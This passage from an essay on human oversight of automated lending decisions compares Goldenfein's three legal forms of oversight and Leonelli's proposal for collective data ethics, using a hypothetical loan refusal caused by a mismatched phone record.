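These laws require humans in different roles. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), Goldenfein distinguishes three legal forms, in which the overseer makes the final decision, operates the system or counts as one input in a supply chain. The forms differ in the overseer's relationship to the organisation that controls the automation, what the overseer can do, and who becomes accountable.

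The loan business could use all of them, roughly as follows:

| Form | Example | What she can change | Where accountability is likely to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision-maker | The clerk who grants or refuses Marta's loan | One decision | On the bank in law, and on the clerk inside the bank |
| System operator | An employee who monitors the scoring software and can suspend it | How the system runs for everybody | On the company that runs the system |
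| Supply-chain input | A contractor who checks disputed records for the broker, at so much per record | One record, before anybody uses it | Between companies, through their contracts |

Article 22 seems mainly concerned with a final decision-maker, and Article 26 of the AI Act with someone closer to a system operator. The contractor, who is easy to overlook, might be the only person in the chain who could have noticed that the phone bill belonged to somebody else. Yet the bank buys her judgement as part of the broker's data and does not know her name. Her position fits an observation cited by Chiodo and colleagues that European law on automated decisions appears to give no weight to human intervention at earlier stages, however substantial.

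Goldenfein argues that much research treats human oversight as one thing, and so cannot explain what oversight does in a particular organisation. This criticism is fair, because an experiment in which volunteers accept or reject a program's advice may help us understand clerks, but it is little help in understanding an engineer who watches a dashboard or a contractor who never sees the final decision.

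However, he overstates the evidence when he writes that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County recognised many scores that were too low, which is a counterexample for at least that kind of mistake.

He suggests that organisations keep overseers partly because managers can use them to balance legal compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. For example, the bank could save money by replacing its clerks with the broker's contractors, and it would no longer employ anyone whom an angry applicant could blame. The effect on the accuracy of refusals would depend on what the contractors could see, but the bank might find the change attractive even if accuracy didn't improve.

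### Asking everyone to examine their own work

All of these laws focus on an organisation or a person at a particular point, whereas Leonelli would involve everybody who handles the data. In addition to the checkpoints described earlier, she proposes that data workers receive continuing training in the ethics of their own practice and meet regularly with people in other roles to examine the history of their data and the possible effects of their choices.

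The training would consist mostly of discussion. Leonelli describes summer schools where data scientists discuss how their methods could affect the interpretation of the data, and what others might later infer with the tools they build. Software engineers look at alternative designs and whom they affect, people who release data look at its reliability and the consequences of sharing it, and people who reuse data look for mismatches in how different sources collected it.

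She expects this to improve the quality of the data as well as the ethics, and the loan case shows how it might. Suppose the broker, the scoring firm and the bank meet every three months. The bank reports that 40 of its 60 successful complaints came from people with common surnames. The bank cannot explain the pattern, and the scoring firm has never seen the complaints, but the broker's programmer immediately recognises his matching rule as the cause. No single company had enough information to find the fault, and if a clerk had only corrected the complaints one by one, the errors would have continued.

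But Leonelli is mainly thinking of scientific research, where people often want others to reuse their data and so have some reason to discuss its faults. A broker that admits to a bad matching rule may lose customers or face claims. SCHUFA would not tell even the woman it had scored how it weighted her data, so it seems unlikely to tell other companies. Leonelli also presents the proposal as a vision and reports no trial of it, so we don't know how many errors such meetings would find.

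The more basic objection is that asking everyone to reflect leaves no one answerable for the outcome. Marta cannot appeal to a discussion group. If the broker, the firm, the bank and the clerk each accept responsibility for some of the consequences, they may all express regret and she may still not get the loan. The participants might even feel that they had done their duty by attending the meeting, which is the box-ticking that Leonelli wants to avoid.

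Most of the reply follows from her own distinction, because many people can share responsibility while one organisation is made accountable to the person affected. The bank could be required to answer Marta, reconsider her application without the phone bill and compensate her for any loss, whoever was at fault. It could then recover the cost from the broker, which would give the broker a financial reason to send its programmer to the next meeting. The meeting would also need someone with the authority to change the matching rule, and a date by which the bank would stop buying the records if nobody had changed the rule.
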